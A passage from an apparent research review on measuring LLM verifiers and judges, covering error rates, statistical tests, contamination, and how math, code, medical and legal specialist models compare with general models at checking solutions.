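In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between judges, because raw accuracy, precision and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and TPR) all change with the mix of cases. Their main example is a set of 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violate a safety rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B scores higher on raw accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75. They also use Youden's J (TPR − FPR), which ranks judges identically because balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2.

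That recommendation is for measuring how often a behavior occurs, where both kinds of mistake distort the estimate. It is less suitable when a model's acceptance is the last check before someone uses the work. A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 has the same balanced accuracy, 0.80, as one with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.1, but it accepts three times as many wrong solutions. Evaluations should therefore report both rates alongside any summary score.

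"F1" also has two meanings in this literature. Under the ordinary definition, a program that accepts every solution scores 0.67 on a balanced pool, which looks respectable. Zheng and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on right ones. The same program then scores 0, and the Coder model that got 7.7% and 100% on these scores 14.3 out of 100. Their measure of accuracy on wrong solutions is also stricter than 1 − FPR, because the verifier must identify the step containing the error.

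Balanced accuracy can fall because the model has become worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, or only because its threshold for accepting a solution has moved. To distinguish the two, testers can ask both models for a score instead of a verdict, for example from 1 to 10, and compute the area under the ROC curve for each. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen right solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If it holds steady while balanced accuracy falls, the threshold has probably moved.

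### Whether gain predicts real resampling

Verifier gain can be calculated without running the procedure it describes, so Lu and colleagues ran the procedure to test the prediction. They paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as verifiers. In each of the 144 pairs, the solver produced solutions until the verifier accepted one, up to a limit of ten attempts. If the verifier accepted none, the last attempt counted as the answer. The improvement in accuracy correlated with the predicted gain, considerably more strongly with ten attempts than with three.

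A formula from Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, explains why more attempts help. If s is the share of solutions that the verifier accepts, the chance of ending with a right answer within N attempts is

precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

counting it as a failure if the verifier accepts nothing. For the invented parent, s is 0.6 and precision is 0.75. The chance is 45% after one attempt, 70% after three and practically 75% after ten, where it stays.

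But the formula applies to one problem at a time, and precision computed from pooled problems can be far too high. Suppose half the problems are easy for the solver (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.1), and the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on both. Pooling them gives p = 0.5, a precision of 0.75 and a predicted gain of 25 points, as for the parent above. Resampling within each problem would give a right answer 96% of the time on the easy problems and 25% on the hard ones. The average is 61%, so the real gain is 11 points, less than half the predicted 25.

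Difficulty varies this much in practice. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages a 27% solve rate on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Iyengar notes that if all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would yield at least one right answer on 96% of them. With the measured solve rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Iyengar also found that judges' error rates change with difficulty, which biases pooled forecasts further.

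Lu and colleagues' correlation is good evidence that pooled gain ranks solver–verifier pairs in roughly the right order, but not that a gain of 0.25 means a 25-point improvement. To measure the actual improvement, one can compute precision for each problem and average the results, or run the resampling.

### Intervals and a paired test

Each rate needs a confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a rate r measured on n independent solutions as √(r(1 − r)/n), and the 95% interval as r ± 1.96 standard errors. For example, an FPR of 0.30 measured on 200 wrong solutions has a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.36.

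A verifier's judgments of several solutions to the same problem are not independent, because a verifier that misunderstands the problem may misjudge them all. Miller calls such groups clusters and gives a corrected formula for the standard error. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one. A simple alternative is the bootstrap, which means drawing whole problems at random with replacement, recomputing the rates, and repeating this a few thousand times to see how much the rates vary.

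Comparing two separate intervals wastes information when both models judged the same solutions. McNemar's test uses only the solutions on which their verdicts differ. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 test items: a new method is right on 8 that the old one got wrong, and wrong on 1 that the old one got right. The other 11, on which both methods are right or both are wrong, don't count. If the methods were equally good, each of the 9 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 4% of the time.

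For a verifier, the test should be run separately on correct and incorrect solutions. A specialist that has become more lenient will accept some solutions that its parent rejected, both correct and incorrect. In a combined test, these gains and losses in accuracy can cancel out and hide a large difference in the two models' false positive rates.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of shared items needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level:

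N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on an item. Distinguishing a score of 65% from one of 60% takes 1,028 items if the models' results correlate at 0.3. By the same formula, detecting a rise in FPR from 0.30 to 0.40 takes about 250 wrong solutions, and detecting the invented specialist's rise to 0.60 takes about 30. These last two figures count only wrong solutions, so a balanced pool must be twice as large, and larger still if it has several solutions per problem. Pairing still reduces the number of items needed. Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the usual unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items.

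A null test, which compares a model with itself, catches noise that the formulas miss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples of a model's outputs before comparing the model with anything else. If two runs of the parent differ by 4 points, a 4-point gap between parent and specialist means little. The same design sets in advance how small a difference counts as no difference. This matters when trying to show that a specialist can still check work, because a small test that finds no significant loss may have been too small to detect one.

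### Other explanations for the result

Even a significant difference can have a cause other than the one under study. Six are common enough to look for each time.

| Confound | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The share of right solutions changed | Raw accuracy or precision moves while TPR and FPR on the fixed pool stay put |
| The verifier accepts nearly everything | TPR and FPR are both close to 1, and raw accuracy is close to p |
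| The comparison model is a sibling | The difference shrinks or reverses when each training stage faces the one before it |
| The specialist saw the test problems in training | It can complete the problems from their opening words, and its advantage fades on newer problems |
| Right answers rest on faulty reasoning | "False rejections" pile up on hard problems, and a human reader finds real errors in them |
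| The pool is too small | The interval for the difference includes zero, or the parent differs as much from itself |

Exposure to the test problems is a particular risk with specialized models, since developers collect as much text from the domain as they can. Wu and colleagues tested for it by giving models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular benchmark, and asking for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing part exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 21.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, the general model it was built from, and 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The mathematics model also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the problems after seeing only the first 60% of each. None of the three models completed any problems from LiveMathBench, a newer set.

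A verifier that remembers the answer can reject a wrong solution without reading it. Since the specialist remembers more than its parent, this would inflate its score and could hide a decline. Zheng and colleagues' collection carries the same risk because its problems come from the test sets of older public benchmarks, including MATH. New problems are the best protection. Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions for their own experiments, but these would only test whether a verifier can check calculation steps.

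The labels can also be wrong. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues' annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems, 18.8% of those to MATH problems, and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. If the labels come from final answers alone, a perfect process verifier would reject all of these flawed solutions, so its "true positive rate" on Omni-MATH would be 48%.

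Many common prompts can create this mismatch. Lu and colleagues' prompt asks whether the reasoning is sound, but their labels for mathematics depend on the final answer. A specialist that stopped checking the reasoning would then have a higher TPR and look better. Testers should either ask only about the final answer or get step-by-step labels from experts. Those labels are also biased, since Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation, mostly because the experts couldn't agree. The remaining solutions are probably clearer, so a model's score on them may overstate how well it judges the arguments that people find hardest to judge.

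## Specialized models as checkers in mathematics, code, medicine and law

Researchers have used specialized models as checkers in mathematics, medicine and law, and have run code models on a mathematics test. Few of these comparisons meet the conditions of a careful test, so interpreting each one depends on how the two models are related and on which kind of mistake they differ.

### Mathematics: missed errors and false alarms

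The largest set of scores is from December 2024, when Zheng and colleagues prompted nineteen language models to find the first wrong step, if any, in each of ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions. Each open model judged every solution eight times, and its most common answer was counted.

The table averages results over the benchmark's four problem sources, which range from grade-school exercises to olympiads. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two percentages, calculated for each source and then averaged.

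| Model | First error found (%) | Correct solutions passed (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 31 | 35 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11 | 94 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general | 46 | 93 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 31 | 96 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general | 34 | 96 | 49.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, reasoning | 69 | 74 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, further trained on step labels | 42 | 90 | 56.5 |

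The clearest gap is between the two 72-billion-parameter models. Both accepted nearly all the correct solutions, but the mathematics model found the first error in 31% of the flawed ones, compared with 46% for the general model. Yang and colleagues had reported that this mathematics model solved problems better than the leading open and closed models, so a lack of mathematical ability is unlikely to explain why it checks poorly.

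Chance can't explain a difference of 15 points on more than 2,200 flawed solutions. The models' own solutions can't account for all of it either, because the mathematics model wrote only about a tenth of the flawed solutions and the general model wrote 7%.

Neither of the 7-billion-parameter models is a usable checker, and which one scores higher depends on the summary score. The mathematics model approved nearly every solution, while the general model failed to pass about two-thirds of the correct ones. The general model scores higher on the harmonic mean, which is pulled toward the lower of the two percentages. On a plain average, the mathematics model leads 53 to 33, but a program that passes every solution would get 50.

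The small general model's figures are also unstable. When Zheng and colleagues used its single most probable output instead of a vote, the model accepted 55% of the correct solutions instead of 35%. The same change barely affected the 72B comparison, with F1 scores of about 43 and 58.

At both sizes, the mathematics models erred by approving flawed work, which is the more dangerous mistake when nobody reads the solutions afterwards. The general models come from the same family but may differ in other ways, so the mathematics training may not be the whole cause. Zheng and colleagues also gave the mathematics models narrower sampling settings than the others, "to ensure their normal generation", perhaps because those models behaved erratically on the default settings. This difference in settings could also have affected the results.

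QwQ-32B-Preview shows that training for problem-solving doesn't always make a model lenient. Alibaba built it as a reasoning model, which works through long chains of thought, and it found the first error twice as often as the general 32B model. Given the flawed cosine solution, it tested the false identity at θ = 30°, got two values with opposite signs, and identified the step containing the error. Strictness alone doesn't explain its higher score, because a model that merely rejected more solutions would often misidentify that step.

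QwQ also raised more false alarms. It passed 74% of the correct solutions, against 96% for the general model, and only 55% on one olympiad set. When Zheng and colleagues used a single most-probable output, its lead shrank from 22 points to about 4. Its pass rate on correct solutions then fell to 49%, perhaps because some of its long chains of thought never reached a verdict. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many outputs were unreadable. They also don't say which model QwQ came from, so its advantage can't be attributed to one part of its training.

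*FATE* (2025), a benchmark of algebra problems that models must solve in a formal proof language, offers some indirect evidence that specialization weakens verification. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialist in formal proofs, reflected less effectively on its informal reasoning than the general reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and its informal reasoning was less accurate as a result. However, reflecting on a solution while writing it differs from judging a finished one, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was not trained from DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialization.

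All the models in the table are about two years old. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench in 2024, so the benchmark leaves little room to distinguish the strongest models. Researchers still use it to test smaller or more specialized checkers, including those in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026).

### Training the mathematics model to judge

The last row of the table comes from a true parent–child comparison. Zheng and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and replaced its output layer with one that classifies each step as right or wrong. They trained it on PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' collection of human judgments of individual steps, after removing the problems that also appear in ProcessBench.

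The F1 score rose from 19.9 to 56.5. The model found the first error in 42% of flawed solutions, up from 11%, and still passed 90% of the correct ones. This suggests much of the knowledge needed for checking had survived the training on solutions, although the new labels may have taught the model some of it.

A process reward model scores individual steps, and its performance depends heavily on the quality of its training labels. Math-Shepherd, an earlier one, learned from automatic labels that estimate how often a step leads to the correct final answer. It scored 31.5, slightly below the general 7B model with no judge training. Zheng and colleagues point out that such labels depend on the particular model that completes the solutions, and that they can mark a wrong step as right when the solution still reaches the correct answer, which is common on olympiad problems.

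Human labels helped within mathematics but apparently not far beyond it. *LSR-Ben* (2026) applies the same kind of test to logical and scientific reasoning. On the paper's mixed set, a 7B mathematics model trained on PRM800K, apparently the same one, found 9.5% of the errors and accepted 91.5% of the correct solutions. Its F1 score was 17.2, while GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, scored 60.6.

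GPT-5.5 didn't lead on every type of problem. On deductive problems, it scored 35.2, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large judge model trained on mathematics, scored 36.7. GPT-5.5 is much newer than the Qwen models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of specialization. It does show that a good score for checking mathematics is a poor guide to how well a model checks other reasoning, even if the model was trained specifically as a judge.

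### Code models on a mathematics test

Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder models at three sizes. The code model scored lower than the general model at 7B (6.7 versus 32.6) and 14B (37.8 versus 52.2), but higher at 32B (56.1 versus 49.3).

Like the mathematics models, the small code models accepted too many flawed solutions. The 7B version passed 99% of the correct solutions but found the first error in fewer than 4% of the flawed ones. At 32B, the code model found the first error in 41% of the flawed solutions and the general model in 34%. This reversal is partly due to the weakness of the general 32B model, which scored lower than the general 14B model. But the 32B code model beat both, so specialization in code did not prevent it from checking mathematics comparatively well.

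These models have had some training in mathematics. In *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe a main training mixture of 70% code, 20% general text and 10% mathematics, with the mathematics taken from the corpus Alibaba had assembled for Qwen2.5-Math. They chose this mixture after trying code alone, with which a 7B model scored 23.8 on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 64.5 with the chosen mixture.

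The small models' instruction data may explain some of their trouble. Hui and colleagues removed most examples that contained no code, because too many of them hurt code generation. The remaining examples were very different from a request to criticize a mathematical argument in words. But if they applied the same filter at every model size, the filter alone can't explain why the 32B model did well.

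None of this shows whether code training makes a model worse at checking code. The training text could even help, because it included commits and pull requests, in which programmers propose changes and may discuss or correct them. Hui and colleagues report strong results on repairing code, which is related to checking. But a repair task starts with a program known to be faulty, so these results don't show whether the model would leave a correct program alone.

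A suitable test would give a code model and its parent the same mix of working and faulty programs, labeled by unit tests that neither model can see. Someone choosing a model to review code should look for such results and give the ProcessBench scores little weight.

### Medicine: approving known failures

The most closely matched pair of specialist and parent models comes from medicine. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) built HuatuoGPT-o1-8B from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most of the added training was practice in answering medical questions.

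The researchers turned the harder questions from a set of medical exams into 40,000 open-ended problems, each with one correct answer. GPT-4o then worked through half of these. When its answer was wrong, it backtracked, tried another approach, checked its reasoning or corrected it, until it reached the reference answer. GPT-4o then rewrote each search as one continuous chain of thought, and the researchers trained the Llama model to imitate the results.

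Reinforcement learning used the other half of the problems. A correct final answer received a reward of 1, a wrong one 0.1, and an output that skipped the thinking stage 0. GPT-4o checked each answer against the reference.

Some of the reasoning the model learned to imitate contains checks, but all of it ends in the correct answer. The training included no practice in judging another model's finished diagnosis, though it did raise the average score on seven medical and biological test sets from 55.4 to 63.9.

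Two years later, *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) used both models as judges. The study started with 40 rare clinical cases, each in five versions that revealed progressively less information. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and GPT-4o-mini wrote diagnoses with their reasoning, and two physicians and two senior medical interns scored them on seven criteria, including diagnostic precision, the range of alternatives considered, and clarity.

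The researchers collected 142 instances that the human experts had scored at 0.25 or below on a scale from 0 to 1. Four models received the full case, the scoring rubric and the correct diagnosis, then scored these failures. A score of 0.75 or more counted as approval.

HuatuoGPT-o1-8B approved all 138 failures for which it gave a valid score. The model it was trained from approved 126 of 142 (89%), and GPT-4o-mini approved 48%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama 3.1 base model to imitate a larger reasoning model, approved 57%. Like HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, it is a small Llama model with further training, so such training doesn't always lead to blanket approval.

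Lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation for many of these approvals, because the judges had the correct answer. In one case, the correct diagnosis was pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but HuatuoGPT-o1-8B diagnosed duodenal atresia, a blockage in the first part of the small intestine. The human experts gave this diagnosis 0. The automated judges gave it full marks, although they only had to compare the two names to notice the mistake.

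The 142 failures were not all wrong diagnoses, since a low score on any criterion was enough for inclusion, and this affects the comparison between judges. GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of the failures on diagnostic precision but 97% on considering alternative diagnoses. The Llama model approved 81% on diagnostic precision, so it was lenient even on a criterion where the reference answer should have made the judgment clear.

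The test can't show whether HuatuoGPT-o1-8B distinguishes good work from bad, because it contained no good work. A program that approved everything would get the same result. The parent model's approval rate was already so high that the specialist had little room to be worse, and a loss of judgment could look the same as a small shift in the approval threshold.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B gave no valid score for four failures, and counting those as rejections would lower its approval rate to 97%. All 142 instances come from the same 40 cases, so they provide less evidence than 142 independent instances would.

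HuatuoGPT-o1-8B also judged some failures that it had written itself, whereas its parent had written none of them. Ajmal M. and colleagues don't report how many were its own, but the experts had scored its outputs lower than GPT-4o-mini's on every criterion, so its share was probably large. Comparing it with its parent therefore mixes a change in judgment with the difference between checking one's own work and checking someone else's.

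They did look for self-preference, by comparing the score each model gave its own outputs with the average score from the other judges. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scored its own outputs 0.096 higher than the other judges did, and GPT-4o-mini scored its own 0.051 higher. But a judge that gives every model high scores would show the same pattern. A test for favoritism would need to check whether HuatuoGPT-o1-8B scores its own outputs higher than equally good ones from GPT-4o-mini.

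The parent's leniency also varies. On ProcessBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed only about 3% of the correct mathematics solutions. A model that approves nearly everything under one prompt may reject nearly everything under another, so it makes sense to test a checker with the exact prompt and scoring scheme it will use in practice.

Specialized judges are still uncommon in published medical research. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 49 studies used judges with no medical specialization. In some of the other six, researchers adapted the judge only through the prompt, for instance by telling a general model to act as a medical expert.

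A broader review of 134 studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much the same. OpenAI models served as judges in 90 of the studies, fine-tuned judges in only 10, and MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, in 4. Most of the evidence for automated judging in medicine therefore comes from general models and may not extend to specialist ones. The counts don't show that general models judge medical work better, since they reflect what researchers chose, perhaps for convenience.

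### Law: specialists trained to score

Legal specialists did better as checkers, but they were trained differently. In *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, Romano, Schwarz and Giofrè (2025) compared seven verifiers on five sets of multiple-choice legal questions. All were reward models, which learn to score solutions or steps. The researchers, who work at Thomson Reuters, had trained two of them on a mixture of general and legal data.

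In the main comparison, a Llama model wrote up to 16 answers to each question, and a verifier picked the one with the highest score. The 8B legal verifier was only slightly better than a general verifier of the same size. The 70B legal verifier was better on many of the tests, but the largest general verifier it was compared with had only 27B parameters, so the legal verifier's advantage may come partly from its size.

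Comparing two models that were both trained to score reasoning steps gives a fairer test of the training data. VersaPRM, an 8B model trained on several fields including law, consistently beat a 7B model trained on mathematics and was more useful on legal questions. This fits the poor results of mathematics-trained judges in *LSR-Ben*.

Even the good legal verifiers added little over majority vote, which takes the most common of the 16 answers and needs no verifier. Choosing with the 70B legal verifier improved on majority vote by about 4.5% in relative terms when a 3B model wrote the answers, and by 1.2% when a 70B model did. The benefit was much larger on a set with 32 options per question, at about 10% with the 70B model's answers. With so many options, both right and wrong answers are spread more thinly, so the most common answer is less reliable.

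These figures measure how well a verifier chooses among candidate answers, not how often it would accept a bad answer presented alone. A law firm would need to know that error rate before letting a model approve a memo on its own.

Romano and colleagues' legal results don't contradict the medical ones, because the models were trained for different tasks. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B was trained to produce answers and then asked for scores, whereas the legal verifiers were trained to give scores from the start. Legal data seems to help a model that is learning to judge, but Romano and colleagues did not test a legal model trained only to answer questions, so it remains open whether that training would help or harm its judgment.

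### Several changes at once

The comparisons are good enough to reject the common shortcut of choosing the best solver in a field as its checker. Qwen2.5-Math-72B was an excellent solver, but a general model of the same size found considerably more errors. The comparisons also give some support to training a checker on judgments, since this greatly helped a mathematics specialist and legal verifiers benefited from relevant data.

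Comparing Qwen2.5-Math with the general Qwen2.5 models can't show that practice in producing answers caused the specialists' weaknesses. The models also differ in pretraining text, instruction data and reinforcement learning, any of which could have changed how readily they report an error. The general models may have had more practice following unusual instructions, such as a request to give the number of the first wrong paragraph.

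HuatuoGPT-o1-8B has a known parent, but its training also added medical material, a long reasoning style copied from GPT-4o, and rewards for correct answers, all at the same time. Chen, Cai and colleagues also evaluated a version trained without reinforcement learning, which averaged 59.8 as a solver. Testing that version as a judge alongside the parent and the finished model would help show where the extra approvals came from, provided the test included correct diagnoses as well as failures.

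Researchers could better test the cause of any decline in checking ability by training copies of one model on different material from the same field. One copy could learn from worked solutions alone, and another from solutions with judgments of their correctness. If only the first became worse at checking, the field's content would probably not be the cause.

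## Checking ability before and after training on solutions

Several research groups have trained a model only to solve problems and measured how well it checked solutions before and after. These experiments compare the specialist with the model it was trained from, which avoids the main weakness of comparing Qwen2.5-Math with its siblings. Checking improved in some models and got worse in others, and in a few cases it improved on one score and got worse on another.

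### Mathematics practice and another model's solutions

In the simplest version of the experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for 1,000 steps each, using reinforcement learning on DAPO-Math-17K, a widely used set of mathematics problems. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the models never had to judge whether a solution was correct during this training.

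The models then judged a fixed pool of solutions that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had written for benchmark problems. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were correct.

| Model | Before training | After solving-only training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | +4.4 |

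The paper's main claim is that better solving does not bring a corresponding improvement in self-verification. The average of the three changes is close to zero, which fits that claim, but only because a loss in one model cancels a gain in another. The 7B model's gain is also hard to reconcile with the claim. A copy trained only to give verdicts reached 69.5, so for this model, training on solving was almost as good for checking as training on checking.

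Part of the mismatch is that the headline concerns a model's verdicts on its *own* answers, and its graph covers only the 1.5B model. That model's solving hardly improved, so its unchanged checking is weak evidence about how better solving would affect checking. When Chen and colleagues scored the most common of the model's 32 answers to each problem, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 54.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark and from 22.4% to 23.4% on a set of olympiad problems. Single attempts may have improved more, since reinforcement learning often makes a model give its most common answer more consistently.

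The 1.5B model also had very little checking ability to lose. When Chen and colleagues used its verdicts to adjust the majority vote on four benchmarks, accuracy barely changed or fell slightly, both before training (+0.2 to −3.6 points) and after it (+0.2 to −2.2 points).

Another of their tests supports the headline claim better. They took solutions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written to 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps to include mistakes. They then asked a starting model, its solving-trained copy and its verdict-trained copy to continue from those steps. A model could succeed only by noticing the mistake, or at least by not relying on it. The solving-trained copy did only marginally better than the starting model. This is a smaller improvement than one would expect, since a stronger solver should recover from a bad start more often even without better checking.

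Chen and colleagues don't report how many solutions the fixed pool held, what share were correct, or how they counted outputs without a readable verdict. These details matter for a 4-point change. If the pool had 500 solutions, a score of 60% would have a 95% interval of about 4 points on either side. And if most solutions were correct, the 3B model could have lost its 4.6 points just by becoming stricter. The results show no consistent effect of solving practice on checking, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

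### Scores that rise because the solutions improve

Specialist models are often made by training them to imitate worked solutions, but few studies have directly tested how this affects checking. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Trust, But Verify*, where they used imitation training as a baseline for a method that trains solving and checking together. They started from the Qwen2.5 *base* models at the same three sizes. They trained one copy of each with supervised fine-tuning on 8,523 of the harder problems in the MATH training set, and another with reinforcement learning on the same problems, with rewards only for solving.

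Each model then solved problems from five benchmarks and judged its own solutions. Each cell below shows the average solving accuracy followed by the average accuracy of the verdicts, both in percent.

| Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After solving-only reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1 / 20.2 | 3.6 / 11.7 | 24.0 / 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.1 / 25.3 | 5.2 / 13.1 | 32.5 / 35.8 |
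| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.5 / 50.5 | 11.3 / 40.0 | 41.7 / 46.6 |

Fine-tuning lowered self-verification accuracy by 8 to 12 points at all three model sizes. It also made the 3B and 7B models much worse at solving problems and left the 1.5B model able to solve almost nothing. These results show that poor fine-tuning can damage both abilities at once, but they leave open whether fine-tuning that improves solving would still damage checking.

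Reinforcement learning made the models better solvers. Verdict accuracy rose at 1.5B and 3B and fell by about 4 points at 7B. Most of the rise in the two smaller models could come from having more correct solutions to accept, rather than from learning to check. A program that accepts every solution has a verdict accuracy equal to the solver's accuracy, and after training the three models' verdicts were only 3 to 5 points more accurate than that program's.

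The 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, give a clearer view because nearly all the solutions were wrong. The 7B base model solved 2.1% of the problems and judged 45.9% of its solutions correctly, so it must have given the right verdict on about 45% of its wrong solutions. After reinforcement learning, the share of problems it solved rose to 12.1%, but the share of solutions it judged correctly fell to 21.7%, which means it gave the right verdict on at most 25% of the wrong ones.

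Even this fall could have occurred without a loss of verification ability. Liu and colleagues asked the model to give each solution one of three ratings, one of which was reserved for solutions without a boxed answer. A base model probably omits the box more often than a trained one, and a missing box is easy to spot. After training, the remaining mistakes would be mathematical and harder to find. Having the model rate the same set of solutions before and after training would have shown whether its ability had declined, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on its own solutions.

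*LaSeR* (2025), which proposes a low-compute way for a model to score its own answers, includes a similar baseline but uses a better summary metric. For this baseline, *LaSeR* trained three models only to solve problems from DeepMath-103K. The metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy in judging its correct solutions and its accuracy in judging its wrong ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores 0.

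| Starting model | Solving accuracy | Self-verification F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B, a Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining | 2.0 → 30.8 | 15.7 → 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 14.8 → 41.8 | 32.9 → 49.2 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, already trained by reinforcement learning | 44.0 → 45.0 | 43.3 → 38.8 |

The two base models improved a lot at both solving and self-verification. Base models haven't been trained to follow requests, so part of the gain probably reflects learning to answer in the expected form. The third model had already had that training. After 500 more steps of training on solving, its solving accuracy rose by one point and its self-verification fell by 4.5 points.

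That average covers very large swings on individual benchmarks, and the choice of score can reverse them:

| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Plain accuracy of verdicts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.6 → 52.9 | 26.7 → 57.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 39.6 → 66.9 | 45.9 → 14.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 47.6 → 78.9 | 55.2 → 28.1 |

The model solved more than 80% of the MATH-500 problems both before and after the extra training. Combining that figure with the two scores gives a rough estimate of how it judged its own solutions. Before the training, it accepted about 94% of its correct solutions and rejected only about 16% of its wrong ones. Afterwards, it accepted about half of the correct ones and rejected about two-thirds of the wrong ones. It had become much stricter but only slightly better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

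The same strictness hurt the model badly on AIME 2024. The final scores imply that it accepted around 8% of its correct solutions and 20% of its wrong ones, which is worse than guessing. Plain accuracy still rose by 27 points, because most of its solutions were wrong and it now rejected most of them. Taken alone, that gain would wrongly suggest that solving practice had made the model much better at checking hard problems.

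This model became more likely to reject solutions, whereas Liu and colleagues' 7B model seems to have become more likely to accept them. Both derive from Qwen2.5-7B and were trained on mathematics. Solving-only rewards don't constrain the threshold for accepting a solution, so it isn't surprising that the threshold drifts in different directions. However, *LaSeR* doesn't report how many of these baselines' verdicts were unreadable, and some of the apparent rejections could be unreadable verdicts.

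### Five specialists with the same parent

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports a broader experiment, with specialists in five domains. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14 million examples of chat, code, mathematics, science and tool use. They then trained five copies of that model, each with 400 steps of reinforcement learning in a single domain: mathematics, coding, science, instruction following, or acting as an agent that uses workplace software. Since the five specialists started from the same model and were trained by the same method, differences between them should come mostly from the domain.

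Each model judged its own work in two ways. For outcome judging, it saw the problem and the final answer. For process judging, it saw the problem and the reasoning with the final answer removed, and had to decide whether the reasoning was "sufficient to support a correct final answer". The model gives one verdict on the whole chain of thought, and the researchers compare it with the ground truth for the final answer. Nobody labelled the individual steps, so this isn't process verification in the usual sense. Reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck would presumably count as sufficient.

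The table compares each specialist with the parent in the specialist's own domain, with the parent's score first. The tests are AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench (programming problems), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a length limit. The agent specialist has no row because the study includes no judging test for agent tasks.

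| Specialist | Solving | Outcome judging | Process judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 56.0 → 77.7 | 72.9 → 81.2 | 91.8 → 93.8 |
| Coding | 55.9 → 65.0 | 84.4 → 87.5 | 95.7 → 94.2 |
| Science | 42.7 → 53.8 | 48.3 → 59.1 | 73.4 → 78.5 |
| Instruction following | 79.5 → 90.9 | 81.6 → 87.4 | 72.3 → 61.6 |

The mathematics and science specialists got better at judging both outcomes and process. The coding specialist improved on outcomes and dropped 1.5 points on process, which is small enough to be noise. Only the instruction-following specialist got much worse, and only on process.

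*To Mix or To Merge* concludes, more pessimistically, that process judging can degrade as a model optimizes for producing answers. It bases this on average solving scores across the models, which correlated at +0.63 with outcome judging and at −0.53 with process judging. Within the specialists' own domains, however, the table shows this pattern only in instruction following.

The correlations are weak evidence. They appear to come from nine models: the parent, the five specialists, and three models that combine all the domains. With nine points, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and neither does. The negative correlation also depends heavily on two models. Recomputing it from the published scores gives about −0.51 for all nine models, −0.35 without a model trained jointly on all the domains, and −0.16 without either that model or the agent specialist.

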